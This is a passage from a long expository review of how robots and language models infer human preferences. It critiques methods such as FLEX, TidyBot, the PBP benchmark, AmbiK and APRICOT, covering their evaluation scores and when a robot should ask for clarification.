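The last column fell slightly, although the paper describes the results as an improvement on every measure. Expansion removed a lot of clutter but caused a few more omissions, which are the worse fault if the omitted number is the laptop's position. On preferences that the network hadn't trained on, the full method's win rate was 21.4 per cent higher than that of the unmasked network with vague instructions. That comparison slightly favours the method, because the researchers ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a robot in an office couldn't identify. Each vague instruction also concerned only one thing, so the test didn't include requests to keep the cup both away from the laptop and close to the table.

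The researchers also used a real Franka arm, a common research robot. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* puts the training data at 50 demonstrations, but the paper reports 1,200, spread evenly over 50 preferences. Two experts gave the demonstrations by moving the arm by hand to match preferences the researchers had assigned. The robot then chose among recorded paths. The gap between its choices and the best available path was 44.8 per cent smaller with GPT-4o's masks than with the unmasked network, and 59.4 per cent smaller with perfect masks.

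Masked IRL can make the robot ignore some of its 19 numbers, but it can't add another. If someone puts a phone on the table, the robot has no number for the phone's position.

### Editing the list after a remark

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a method developed at MIT and New York University that can both lengthen and shorten a robot's list of things that matter. It uses three operations, Add, Generalize and Mask, all of which rely on GPT-4o. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee over a table that holds a laptop, a phone and a wooden bowl, and only the bowl is on its list. A person types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

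| Stage | Objects on the robot's list |
|---|---|
| Before the remark | Bowl |
| After Add | Bowl, laptop |
| After Generalize | Bowl, electronics |
| After Mask | Electronics |

In the Add step, GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the original request, any earlier corrections, the new remark and the current list of features. It checks whether the list already covers the remark. Here it doesn't, so GPT-4o proposes one new feature, closeness to the laptop, and writes a short program to measure it. The sample program it is given to follow adds up how far the gripper is inside a 0.4 m margin around the object at 21 moments along the path. A moment at 0.1 m from the laptop adds 0.3, and a moment outside the margin adds nothing.

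Generalize starts by asking GPT-4o why the person might have said this. The answer should be something like "to protect devices that liquid would damage". GPT-4o then decides whether any feature on the list should cover more objects that fit that purpose. According to the FLEX researcher Nathan Dennler, quoted in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026), a language model can do this because its training text includes many people complaining about wet phones and coffee-soaked computers.

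The robot gets more help here than the press accounts suggest. In the Franka tests, the scene description lists each object's properties, and GPT-4o is allowed to generalize only to a property on those lists. The laptop's are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's include "metal" and "electronic". GPT-4o has to select "electronic" as the property that matters, because coffee could spill, and treat "metal" as a coincidence. The list already labels the phone as electronic, whereas a robot in a real office would have to work that out from its cameras. The sample program also averages over matching objects, so going near the laptop counts half as much when there is a phone on the table too.

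In the Mask step, GPT-4o considers each feature separately and decides whether it is still relevant to what the robot has to do. It drops the bowl because the bowl has nothing to do with spilling coffee on electronics. In one of the paper's examples, the robot removes the bowl from its list while the bowl is still on the table. News accounts by Infobae and in OKDIARIO's *Le pidieron a un brazo robótico virtual que no derramara el café* instead describe this step as computer vision removing objects that are no longer in the room.

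FLEX uses her remark only to decide which things matter. Once that list is settled, the robot relearns their weights from demonstrations, using the Bayesian method from the previous section. So if she says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores "even further", even though she is asking for more distance. QuickLAP, by contrast, takes a suggested weight from the remark.

The order of the operations matters because each works on the previous one's output. If Generalize ran before Add, the laptop would not yet be on the list to generalize from, and the robot would protect the laptop but ignore the phone until somebody corrected it again. If Mask ran before Generalize, it might delete a phone already on the list from an earlier correction, because the new remark mentions only the laptop. Running Generalize first would have merged the two into electronics. Other orders can produce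 the same list, but only by going through the operations again.

### How FLEX scored

The researchers scored behaviour by its normalized reward:

R̂ = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst).

R is the score of the robot's path according to the person's true preference, and R_best and R_worst are the scores of the best and worst paths. If the best path scores −28 and the worst −78, a path that scores −43 has a normalized reward of (−43 + 78)/(−28 + 78) = 35/50, or 0.70. A result of 1 means the robot behaved as well as possible. But 0.70 doesn't mean it got 70 per cent of anything right, and the same path would get a higher figure if the worst path scored lower.

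The first tests used a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, a simulated robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle, with a fridge as a distraction. In the other, it had to avoid lava and a swamp but not a meadow. Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three edits. The tests compared FLEX with ALGAE, which can only add features; a method that starts with an exhaustive list and can only mask features; and a method that prompts GPT-4o once for the whole new list.

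| Edits needed | FLEX | Add-only | Mask-only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

For cases that need all three edits, OKDIARIO contrasts FLEX's 0.99 with 0.69. Both figures are correct, but 0.69 is the weakest competitor's result, and the mask-only method reached 0.83. The most interesting comparison is with the single prompt, which uses the same language model, GPT-4o, without the three steps. It nearly matched FLEX when the list needed an addition and a deletion, but reached only 0.64 when it needed just an addition. Splitting the job into steps seems to have made GPT-4o more reliable.

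GPT-4o still made mistakes. In a separate check of 105 trials for each operation, it made the wrong edit 8.6 per cent of the time with Add, 5.7 per cent with Generalize and 3.8 per cent with Mask. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one wrong edit. The scores in the table are too high for that many serious errors, so either most wrong edits did little harm or the five random layouts per scenario were too few to reveal the damage.

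The next tests used a simulated Franka arm and three tasks. The arm carried coffee past a laptop and a phone, a lit candle past tissues and a paper towel roll, or a bowling ball past a wineglass and a ceramic plate. Each table also held something harmless, such as a fork. The robot received five corrections, and the objects changed between corrections.

In the coffee sequence, the person first mistakenly asks the robot to go near the bowl. She then tells it not to spill on her laptop, and after that to ignore the bowl. Next, a phone appears right beside the laptop. The robot steers clear of both, so she is satisfied and doesn't notice that its list of things that matter contains only the laptop. It avoids the phone only because the phone is beside the laptop. When the laptop disappears, the robot carries the coffee over the phone, and she has to say, "Don't spill on my phone too."

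FLEX generally learned the preference after one or two corrections and kept its high score through all five stages. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they collected irrelevant features and fitted their lists to the objects on the table at the time. But the researchers designed the sequences to require each of the three operations at some point, which put methods with only one of them at a disadvantage.

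### Twelve people and a simulated arm

The researchers recruited 12 people, six women and six men, from a university pool. Five had little or no experience of robots. Each participant tried three methods (FLEX, add-only and mask-only), using a different task for each method. At every stage, they watched the robot's current path and a goal path, then typed a correction to bring the robot's path closer to the goal path.

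The participants saw all of this in simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically, which the researchers considered unsafe. Experts separately recorded demonstrations on a real Franka arm. When the researchers later combined these with the participants' typed corrections, FLEX could still learn the right reward, but nobody in the study corrected a physical robot and watched it change its behaviour.

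Participants gave FLEX the highest average rating on all five questions. They rated it significantly higher than the add-only method for doing the task, understanding what they meant and leaving other behaviour alone, but significantly higher than the mask-only method only for understanding. The differences in ease of use and collaboration could be due to chance.

Infobae gives the time for a complete edit as about five seconds, roughly as long as QuickLAP takes to process a spoken remark.

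### When the person meant only that laptop

She may have meant only that laptop. Perhaps it has tomorrow's lecture on it, while the phone is waterproof and sits where she likes her coffee. A robot that has replaced "laptop" with "electronics" has generalized too far and will keep the cup away from both. Further demonstrations can't fix this, because going near the phone and going near the laptop now produce the same feature value, so once again no choice of weights can distinguish them.

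Generalizing from one remark is still often a reasonable gamble. If the robot avoids a phone unnecessarily, the person waits a few extra seconds, but if it ignores one it should have avoided, the phone may break. Generalizing is harder to justify when the remark tells the robot to act on an object rather than avoid it. For example, "Throw away that paper cup" doesn't justify throwing away every paper cup in the office.

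A single example also doesn't show a robot which category of objects matters. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), which FLEX's Generalize step draws on, warns that a robot that watches someone keep coffee away from a laptop may learn to avoid only laptops when she means all water-sensitive objects. Its method has a language model infer the purpose from demonstrations and uses that purpose to match new objects to familiar ones. The paper also shows how much the matches depend on which purpose the model infers. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be packing art supplies, in which case modelling clay should go in the bag too, or painting supplies, in which case it should stay out.

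None of these studies measured how often a robot applies a remark more widely than the person meant. In the FLEX tests, the researchers decided beforehand that the preference covered a whole category, such as all electronics, and gave participants a goal path based on it. A robot that always generalized from laptops to all electronics would have scored well. The questionnaire asked whether the robot had changed things the participant didn't want changed, but a participant told to protect all electronics wouldn't object when the robot avoided the phone.

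The separate check of GPT-4o's edits comes closest, because it counted unnecessary generalizations as errors. It ran the Generalize step on each scenario's starting list, but in the kitchen version only one of the seven lists included a stove that should not have been generalized. The step therefore had few chances to make this error, and the 5.7 per cent error rate combines unnecessary generalizations with missed and incorrect ones. Two of the kitchen scenarios also show that the words alone can't always determine the correct answer. Both have the same starting list and the same remark, "Don't burn yourself on the stove", but the robot should generalize to all heat sources in one and keep the stove as it is in the other.

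A proper test would collect the same remark from people who meant only the laptop and from people who meant everything electronic, and count the robot's mistakes with each group. FLEX might do badly with the first group. Its developers acknowledge that a language model's common sense handles widely shared preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. Yet Infobae quotes the laboratory's head, Andreea Bobu, as saying that people care about different things in every home and that FLEX can learn them from a sentence or two. The tests support her claim about learning from a sentence or two for preferences that most people share. They provide no evidence about whether FLEX can do the same for someone who worries only about her laptop and is happy to have her coffee beside the phone.

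## Can a robot learn a person's habits from a few examples?

A robot needs evidence about a particular person to learn that she worries about her laptop but likes her coffee beside the phone, because it can't work this out from common sense. Years of doing things her own way have usually left such evidence. Researchers first used this kind of evidence for tidying, since a full shelf shows how its owner sorts her belongings.

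### Guessing from other people's shelves

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, had a robot predict whether a person would keep two items on the same shelf, with the method online shops use to recommend products. A shop predicts what a customer will buy based on her own purchases and those of people with similar tastes.

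The researchers surveyed 1,284 people online about 22 kinds of groceries. Each person said no (0), maybe (0.5) or yes (1) to sharing a shelf for about 30 of 179 pairs. The method predicts a missing answer as

r = μ + b_pair + b_person + s · t.

Here μ is the average answer, about 0.38 in this survey. The term b_pair is positive for items that most people keep together, such as pasta and rice, and negative for items that most people separate, such as candy and olive oil. The term b_person allows for people who say yes more or less often than average. The last term covers individual taste. It uses two lists of three numbers, s for the pair and t for the person, which the computer finds by fitting the known answers. In an invented example, pasta and rice add 0.3, the person's general tendency subtracts 0.1 and her taste adds 0.3. The prediction is then 0.88, so the two probably belong together.

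A second step divides the groceries among the available shelves to satisfy as many of these predictions as possible. In one demonstration, when someone moved the coffee from the shelf with the tea to the shelf with the flour, the system planned separate shelves for cake mix and sugar in response.

Abdo and colleagues then gave a PR2, a two-armed research robot, shelves with 15 items arranged to one person's taste and two more items to put away. Over 25 runs, it chose the right shelf for 82 per cent of the remaining items. Fifteen volunteers tried the same task with strangers' shelves and placed 93 per cent correctly when two items were left over. In this small comparison, the volunteers, who had never seen the survey, did better than the robot did with answers from 1,284 people.

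Fifteen items is also a lot of evidence. When the researchers left only five of the 17 items to learn from, the method did worse than one that ignored the person and used everyone's average answers.

### Turning a few placements into a rule

A language model can work from fewer examples because it has already learned a lot about objects in training. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a person typed a few examples of where objects belong, and a language model summarized them as a rule and applied it to new objects.

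In one example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model's summary is that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then puts black socks in the closet and a white shirt in the drawer. When the model places the new clothes without writing a summary first, it puts the black socks in the drawer and the white shirt in the closet, as though the person were separating socks from shirts.

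The researchers wrote 96 test scenarios with two example placements for each drawer, shelf or other container.

| Method | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model's common sense, no examples | 45.6% |
| Language model with examples, no summary | 78.5% |
| Same place as the most similar example, judged by the CLIP image-and-text model | 83.7% |
| Language model with examples, summary first | 91.2% |
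| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The language model did worse than matching each object to the most similar example unless it used a summary. Some summaries failed because they listed the example objects without finding a category, which doesn't help with new objects, or merged "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers". The high score for human summaries shows that nearly all the scenarios followed a rule that fits in a sentence, but the arrangement of a real cupboard may not.

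On a physical robot, the method put away 85.0 per cent of 240 objects. The language model chose the right container for every object that the robot located, so the failures came from finding, recognizing and handling objects. The summary also made recognition easier, since the robot had to distinguish only a few categories. The robot's image classifier was right 95.5 per cent of the time with the summary's categories and 52.3 per cent with the names of all the test objects.

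In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) retrained the language model itself, GPT-3.5, to tidy simulated homes. The model first imitated example plans from a program that knew where everything belonged. It then attempted 20 training tasks per home, five times each, and the researchers retrained it on the plans that had put something in the right place. They did this twice. They scored the model by the net gain in correctly placed objects divided by the number misplaced at the start, so a robot that makes the mess worse gets a negative score.

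On new tasks, the untrained planner scored between −30.2 and −3.6 per cent in the four homes, and the retrained one scored between 20.4 and 43.3 per cent. The retrained planner kept most of this ability in a home it hadn't trained in. But part of the gain came from writing plans that the simulated robot could carry out. The "personal" preferences came from Housekeep, a tidying test whose creators collected judgments from many people. Wu and colleagues class that work as learning generic rules averaged over users. Han and colleagues showed that a planner can learn where things go in a set of homes with enough practice, which is a different problem from learning one person's habits from a few examples.

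### Three demonstrations and a vague request

Preference-based Planning (PBP) tests a wider range of habits, with 290 preferences at three levels. Xu and colleagues published it at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing.

| Level | Preferences | What they settle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 75 | How to carry out one action | Fill the cup halfway |
| Option | 135 | How to treat things and where to put them | Keep fruit in the fridge |
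| Sequence | 80 | What order to do tasks in | Clean after cooking |

The test uses 50 simulated scenes, including kitchens, offices and grocery shops, with more than 3,000 objects. Each of its 5,000 test groups contains three demonstrations, a new scene and an underspecified request. The demonstrations aren't labelled with the preference they show, and they can show several at once, so the model has to work out which one is relevant to the request.

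In one of the paper's cases, a person puts fruit on the bed. In the first demonstration, an orange and an apple go on the bed and a DVD goes on the table. In the second, a banana and an orange go on the bed and a club sandwich goes on the countertop. In the third, a strawberry goes on the bed, a pen on the table and a textbook on the bookshelf. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. Llama 3, a small language model, put all three on the bed. GPT-4.1 put only the fruit there and left the pencil where it was. Xu and colleagues consider GPT-4.1's answer better, though they say the pencil should ideally go on the table, like the pen.

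Their two-stage method, called InTU, resembles TidyBot's. The model first states the preference in words, then plans from that statement. In symbols,

Ŝ = argmax P(S | D, I, E), then Â = argmax P(A | I, Ŝ, E).

D stands for the demonstrations, I for the instruction and E for the current scene. The first stage picks the most probable preference S, written as a sentence, given all three, and the second picks the most probable sequence of actions A. The language models answer two prompts rather than calculating these probabilities explicitly. D is missing from the second formula because the planner isn't given the demonstrations, so any detail left out of S is lost. If S is "keep drinks away from electronics" but the person meant only her laptop, the planner can't correct the error.

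### Counting the edits in a plan

Xu and colleagues score a plan by its edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, from the correct plan. This is the fewest actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one plan into the other. In an invented example, a person washes apples and keeps them in the fridge, and the robot has to put one away.

| Correct plan | Robot's plan | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|
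| Move to apple | Move to apple | None |
| Pick up apple | Pick up apple | None |
| Move to sink | | Insert |
| Wash apple | | Insert |
| Move to fridge | Move to table | Replace |
| Place apple in fridge | Place apple on table | Replace |

The distance is four. A pass-or-fail score would treat this plan the same as one that ignored the apple altogether.

The measure heavily penalizes actions done in the wrong order. Suppose the correct plan is to make coffee in three actions and then wash up in three more. A robot that washes up first performs all six of the right actions, but its plan has a distance of six, the same as a plan with six wrong actions.

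### Is the problem inference or planning?

The main experiments leave out the action level. In the results below, Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model that accepts images, received the demonstrations as video frames taken once a second.

| What Gemini planned from | Error at the option level | Error at the sequence level |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations directly | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| The preference it had inferred and stated | 4.28 | 12.57 |
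| The true preference | 0.16 | 10.24 |
| *Average length of a correct plan* | *15.80* | *35.87* |

At the option level, Gemini's plans were almost perfect when it was given the true preference, so it can clearly plan these tasks. When it used the preference it had inferred, only the sentence stating the preference changed, while the request, scene and planning prompt stayed the same. The difference between 4.28 and 0.16 is therefore due to getting the preference wrong.

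Stating the preference cut the error from 8.72 to 4.28, but the prompt for planning directly doesn't mention preferences, so Gemini may not have considered them. Xu and colleagues checked this by telling it to work out the preference silently and output only a plan. The error was then 4.56, so prompting Gemini to consider the preference accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and writing it down added little. Writing it down helped more with ordering, where the silent version scored 15.73 and the two-stage method scored 12.57 in the main results and 12.10 in the appendix. It also lets a person read "fruit goes on the bed" and object, a practical advantage that the scores don't measure.

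Xu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is inferring the preference, not generating actions, but the sequence-level results support this less well. Even when Gemini was given the true preference, its ordering plans needed 10.24 edits, more than four-fifths as many as when it inferred the preference itself. These plans are more than twice as long and combine several tasks, so there is more to get wrong.

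Some of that error may also come from the scoring. The four strongest models scored between 9.17 and 10.24 when given the true preference, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 10.31. It would be odd for such different models to be equally bad at planning. The test compares every plan with a single correct sequence and enforces strict order at this level, so it may count some harmless differences as mistakes.

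Weaker models also had trouble planning at the option level. EILEV, a model built to learn from first-person video, had an error of 12.88 when it planned directly and still had an error of 11.18 when it was given the true preference.

### What the demonstrations contribute

Xu and colleagues also measured how often each model named the right preference before it planned anything. Some models received symbolic input, a written record of the objects and actions, so they didn't have to interpret video.

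| Model and input | Level | With three demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, symbolic | Option | 92.48% | 82.01% |
| | Sequence | 78.01% | 18.71% |
| | Overall | 85.25% | 50.36% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video | Option | 63.28% | 31.92% |
| | Sequence | 52.10% | 14.28% |
| | Overall | 57.69% | 23.10% |

Both models lost about 35 percentage points overall without the demonstrations, so they were clearly learning something from them. But nearly all of GPT-5.5's loss was in ordering. At the option level, it still named the right preference 82 per cent of the time while knowing nothing about the person. Most of these answers must be guessable from the request, the scene and common sense, so a score of 92 per cent is weak evidence of how well the model learns an individual's habits. TidyBot's scenarios were a better test because fewer than half could be answered correctly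 using common sense alone.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives its simulated people unusual preferences so that a model can't guess what "my favorite drink" means from what most people like.

The paper attributes the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini to the difficulty of inferring a preference from video. That is plausible, but the experiment changes the model and the input together. The researchers didn't test Gemini on the written records or GPT-5.5 on video, which it accepts. The overall gap was about 27 points both with and without demonstrations. If watching the demonstrations were the main difficulty, the gap should have shrunk without them. Gemini may have learned less about the new scene from its input, or it may be worse at this kind of inference.

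More demonstrations generally helped, with diminishing returns between one and five. EILEV sometimes did worse with five than with fewer, apparently because the extra video added more noise than information.

### Taking a habit to another room

A robot that learns a person's habit in one kitchen should still apply it in another. Xu and colleagues compared tests that used the same room and objects as the demonstrations with tests in which only the preference stayed the same.

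| Model and input | Level | Same room | New room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, symbolic | Option | 95.01% | 92.48% |
| | Sequence | 86.90% | 78.01% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video | Option | 65.89% | 63.28% |
| | Sequence | 68.21% | 52.10% |

Scores for placement preferences fell little after the move. Scores for ordering preferences fell more, with Gemini dropping 16 points and GPT-5.5 dropping nine. The models that used video also tended to succeed on different test cases in the two settings, which suggests that they had partly learned what the room looked like.

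Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that stating a preference in words helps it transfer, because the words leave out details such as wallpaper and furniture. The table doesn't test that explanation, because every model in it had to state the preference in words, whether it was given videos or written records. It does show that the models given written demonstrations handled a new room better. A test of the explanation would use the same videos to compare models that state the preference with models that don't, in both familiar and new rooms.

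### How this differs from watching a real person

The people in PBP are simulated by a program that sampled a preference and a scene and a rule-based planner that acted out the preference. A real person might leave the apple unwashed on one of the three days because she was late, and a robot with only three examples would have to decide whether that was a slip or an exception. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic and that labels fixed in advance may miss finer differences in how people behave. They also supply the relevant demonstrations, whereas a working robot would first have to find them in its long-term memory.

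The prompts also make the task easier by listing all the possible preferences, with instructions to choose one. A robot in an office has no such list, and even if it did, the list might not include what the woman with the laptop wants. The prompt for planning directly from demonstrations doesn't include the list either, so some of the two-stage method's advantage may come from having the options listed.

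Fixed labels also can't account for people changing their minds. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* gives each simulated person an original and an updated set of preferences, so the right answer to the same request in the same room can change.

Models released since Xu and colleagues ran their tests would probably score higher. In the paper's archived results, scores for naming the preference from written records rose from 79.60 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 81.56 for GPT-5.2 and 85.25 for GPT-5.5. But the error in GPT-5.5's two-stage plans was no lower than in GPT-5.2's.

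A robot with a correct plan also has to carry out the right movements. PBP's plans consist of ready-made actions such as "pick up apple", and the simulator moves the arm. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and words directly into arm movements. The prompt stated the preference, for example that a mug's handle should face outward, so the models didn't have to infer it. They still struggled to follow preferences they hadn't trained on. They could learn single preferences by training on demonstrations, but had difficulty applying them to new layouts and tasks or combining two at once. Knowing the true preference helps these models much less than it helped Gemini.

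Software that acts for people on their phones has a similar weakness. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave seven leading models vague requests from a simulated user, along with access to that user's past activity. The best scores were 91.6 per cent for completing the required actions but only 47.7 per cent for getting the whole task right for that user. The test also included details that could not be inferred from the user's history, so the model had to ask for them.

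## When should a robot ask instead of guessing?

When a robot can't infer what a person wants, it can ask her. But each question interrupts her, so the robot has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption. In the coffee example, one demonstration left the robot 77 per cent sure that she minds coffee passing over her laptop. If she minds, the short route over the laptop scores 2 points worse than the long route around it. If she doesn't, the long route scores 1 point worse because it is a metre longer. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss of each guess.

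| Robot's guess | Loss if the laptop matters | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 2 | 0 | 1.53 |
| Long route | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |

If the robot has to guess, it should take the long route. A question that settled the matter would save the remaining 0.23 points. One point is the penalty for one metre of travel, so the robot should ask only if the question would bother her less than an extra 23 cm on the route. If she is on the phone, a question would probably bother her more than that, so the robot should go round the laptop without asking.

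A question isn't always worth most when the robot is most uncertain. This one would be worth 0.5 at even odds, but it would be worth most, 0.67, if the robot were only one-third sure that she minds, because the two routes would then have equal expected losses. Higher stakes don't always make a question more valuable either. If the penalty for passing over the laptop were 30 instead of 3 and the robot were still 77 per cent sure that she minds, it would still take the long route, and the question would still be worth 0.23. The question would be worth more if the long route were longer, for example because it went down a floor and back up.

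All of this assumes she answers correctly. If she is half listening and gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the value of the question drops from 0.23 to 0.06, because a mistaken "it's fine" leads the robot to carry the cup over the laptop.

### What a question costs the person

An interruption is more annoying if it comes soon after another. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a method that takes this into account when a robot and a person take turns on a task such as cooking. In the paper's example, the person asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils some water, so the robot fetches pasta. It can't tell which pasta dish she is making, so it asks whether she wants red or white sauce.

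BALI sets the cost of a question at its maximum just after the robot has asked one. The cost then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when

H > C(t) · log n,

where H is its uncertainty about her goal, n is the number of goals it considers plausible, and C(t) is the cost of a question t turns after the last one. The greatest uncertainty that n goals can produce is log n, so the rule in effect compares the cost with H as a share of its maximum. Suppose the robot gives one dish a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, which is 68 per cent of the maximum. If the cost starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3 over ten turns (invented settings), the robot stays quiet for three turns and asks on the fourth.

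Ghose and colleagues found that BALI made significantly fewer mistakes in simulated cooking and a small real-world trial than other methods, including ones that used only the person's words or only her actions. But the rule considers only how uncertain the robot is, not how serious a mistake would be. With the settings above, the robot would ask her to choose between two sauces she likes equally, but wouldn't ask about a 2 per cent chance that one of them contains something she is allergic to.

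### Preference, common sense and safety

The subject of a question also affects how annoying it is. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which clarifications made up about 4 per cent of spontaneous conversation and 11 per cent of exchanges where one person follows another's instructions. People expect a helper to ask some questions, but not ones with obvious answers.

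AmbiK is a collection of 1,000 ambiguous instructions to a kitchen robot, each paired with a clear version. It sorts the instructions by what the robot needs to know to resolve the ambiguity.

| Type of ambiguity | Share | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 42% | A glass mug or a ceramic one for the coffee | Always ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Which appliance to use for toasting bread | Rarely ask |
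| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate can go in the microwave | Ask sparingly, though an obvious question does less harm |

The policy on common sense comes from Grice's maxims. Most people want their vegetables washed before the robot makes a salad, so a speaker who wants them unwashed should say so. The mug has no such default. A wrong guess about safety can hurt someone or damage the robot, so even a small doubt can justify a question. But the person's wishes don't settle doubts about safety. If she says a metal-rimmed plate is fine in the microwave, the robot still shouldn't put it there.

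Always asking is a better policy in a test than in an office. Ivanova and colleagues deliberately left out any memory of earlier sessions so that a choice between two mugs would always be ambiguous. But an office robot that has seen someone take the ceramic mug every morning for a month has little to gain by asking which mug they want.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested methods for detecting when to ask. One, KnowNo, has a language model list possible next actions, then keeps enough of them to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. If only one action is left, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks. All the methods performed poorly on AmbiK, and the researchers concluded that the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. They tested no model newer than GPT-4 or Llama 3, so current models may do better.

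### Inferring a goal from conversation

Once the person has replied, the robot has to infer her goal from her answer. Earlier methods chose among goals that engineers had listed in advance. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write the goals as sentences and applies Bayes' rule to those instead of to weights. This requires P(u | g), the probability that someone with goal g would say the words u, which is hard to estimate. The paper's method, GOOD, tells a language model to role-play a person who wants g and uses the probability the model assigns to u.

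The list also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. This lets the robot detect when the list is missing a goal. In the invented figures below, the robot starts with only two real goals, cocoa and noodles.

| Goal | Probability after "I'd like something sweet" | Probability after "I'd like something refreshing" |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 0.7 | 0.1 |
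| Noodles | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unspecified | 0.2 | 0.8 |

After the second remark, the unspecified goal is the most probable, so GOOD has the language model propose new goals, such as iced tea. Ordinary Bayesian inference would have split the probability between cocoa and noodles, just as a robot without a laptop feature picks the wrong explanation.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping and on household tasks in a simulator, with a language model playing the person. GOOD clearly did better than a version without the probabilities, but human raters saw no significant improvement over a simpler version that kept no list of goals and acted on the whole conversation. Language models can already make good use of a transcript, so the main advantage of explicit probabilities may be that they show when the robot is unsure. GOOD made little use of this, since the robot asked a question in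 every round, up to a limit of 20.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a version of GOOD in which the language model compares goals in pairs and counts each goal's wins and losses. The robot treats a goal as certain only if its estimated win rate is high and the estimate is precise enough. A goal that has won eight comparisons out of nine is therefore more likely to qualify as certain than one that has won its only comparison.

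### Choosing questions about a full fridge

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) gives a robot a rule for when to stop asking questions. The robot puts away groceries after seeing two demonstrations of how a person fills her fridge. A language model proposes five preferences that fit both demonstrations, and the robot makes a plan for each. It then calculates how much worse each plan would be than the best available one, averaged over the five preferences. If this average is low enough for some plan, the robot stops asking and uses that plan.

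This is the same calculation as for the two routes, except that the robot compares the expected loss with a fixed threshold instead of the penalty for asking. Suppose the demonstrations fit two preferences equally well: all fruit goes on the top shelf, or all fruit except tropical fruit does. If the robot has three apples and a pineapple to put away, either plan has an even chance of misplacing one item in four, an expected loss of 0.125. That exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the robot would ask. If it has only apples, the two plans agree, so it doesn't need to ask until there is tropical fruit to put away.

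The robot asks only yes-or-no questions. A language model drafts several for each pair of preferences, and the robot picks the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. With five equally likely preferences, a question that separates two of them from the other three gives 0.97 bits of information on average, compared with 0.72 bits for asking whether one particular preference is right.

Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulated tests, with a language model answering for the person. In the table, the question counts for the two middle methods are calculated from the reported percentage savings.

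| Method | Found the right preference | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |
| Language model chooses the questions and picks from a list of candidate preferences | 43% | about 4.0 |
| Language model runs the whole conversation | 39% | about 7.7 |
| No questions, only a summary of the demonstrations, as in TidyBot | 35% | 0 |

The language model running the whole conversation tended to use up its questions going through every possible preference for one type of food. It found the right preference only four percentage points more often than the method that asked nothing. APRICOT was still wrong 42 per cent of the time, although the scoring was strict, since a preference counted as right only if it led to a plan with every item in the correct place. APRICOT also assumes that one of its five candidates is right, so if none is, even good questions only help the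 robot choose among wrong answers.

APRICOT also checks that the food will fit by testing each planned position against a 3D model of the fridge, and it revises the plan if objects would collide. In one of nine scenarios with a physical robot, the first plan put a red bell pepper and a pineapple on a bottom shelf that couldn't hold both, so the robot moved the pepper to the top shelf. In the most crowded fridges, APRICOT found collision-free places for 96 per cent of the objects and satisfied the preference for 89 per cent. The second figure uses the preference APRICOT inferred, so it doesn't show how often the food went where the person wanted it.

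### Turning answers into standing rules

APRICOT asks about the groceries at hand. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method meant to let one conversation cover many later requests. CLIPR turns a person's answers into standing rules, which are preferences that the robot stores in words and applies to later tasks until somebody changes them.

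CLIPR starts with about ten examples of the requests the robot will receive, each with a list of possible actions but no correct answers. A language model looks for ways in which the actions differ, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or sugary snacks, and asks the person about any they haven't mentioned. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or reaches its question limit, then writes numbered rules such as "Always serve drinks cold; never hot." For each later request, a language model reads the rules and picks one of the available actions.

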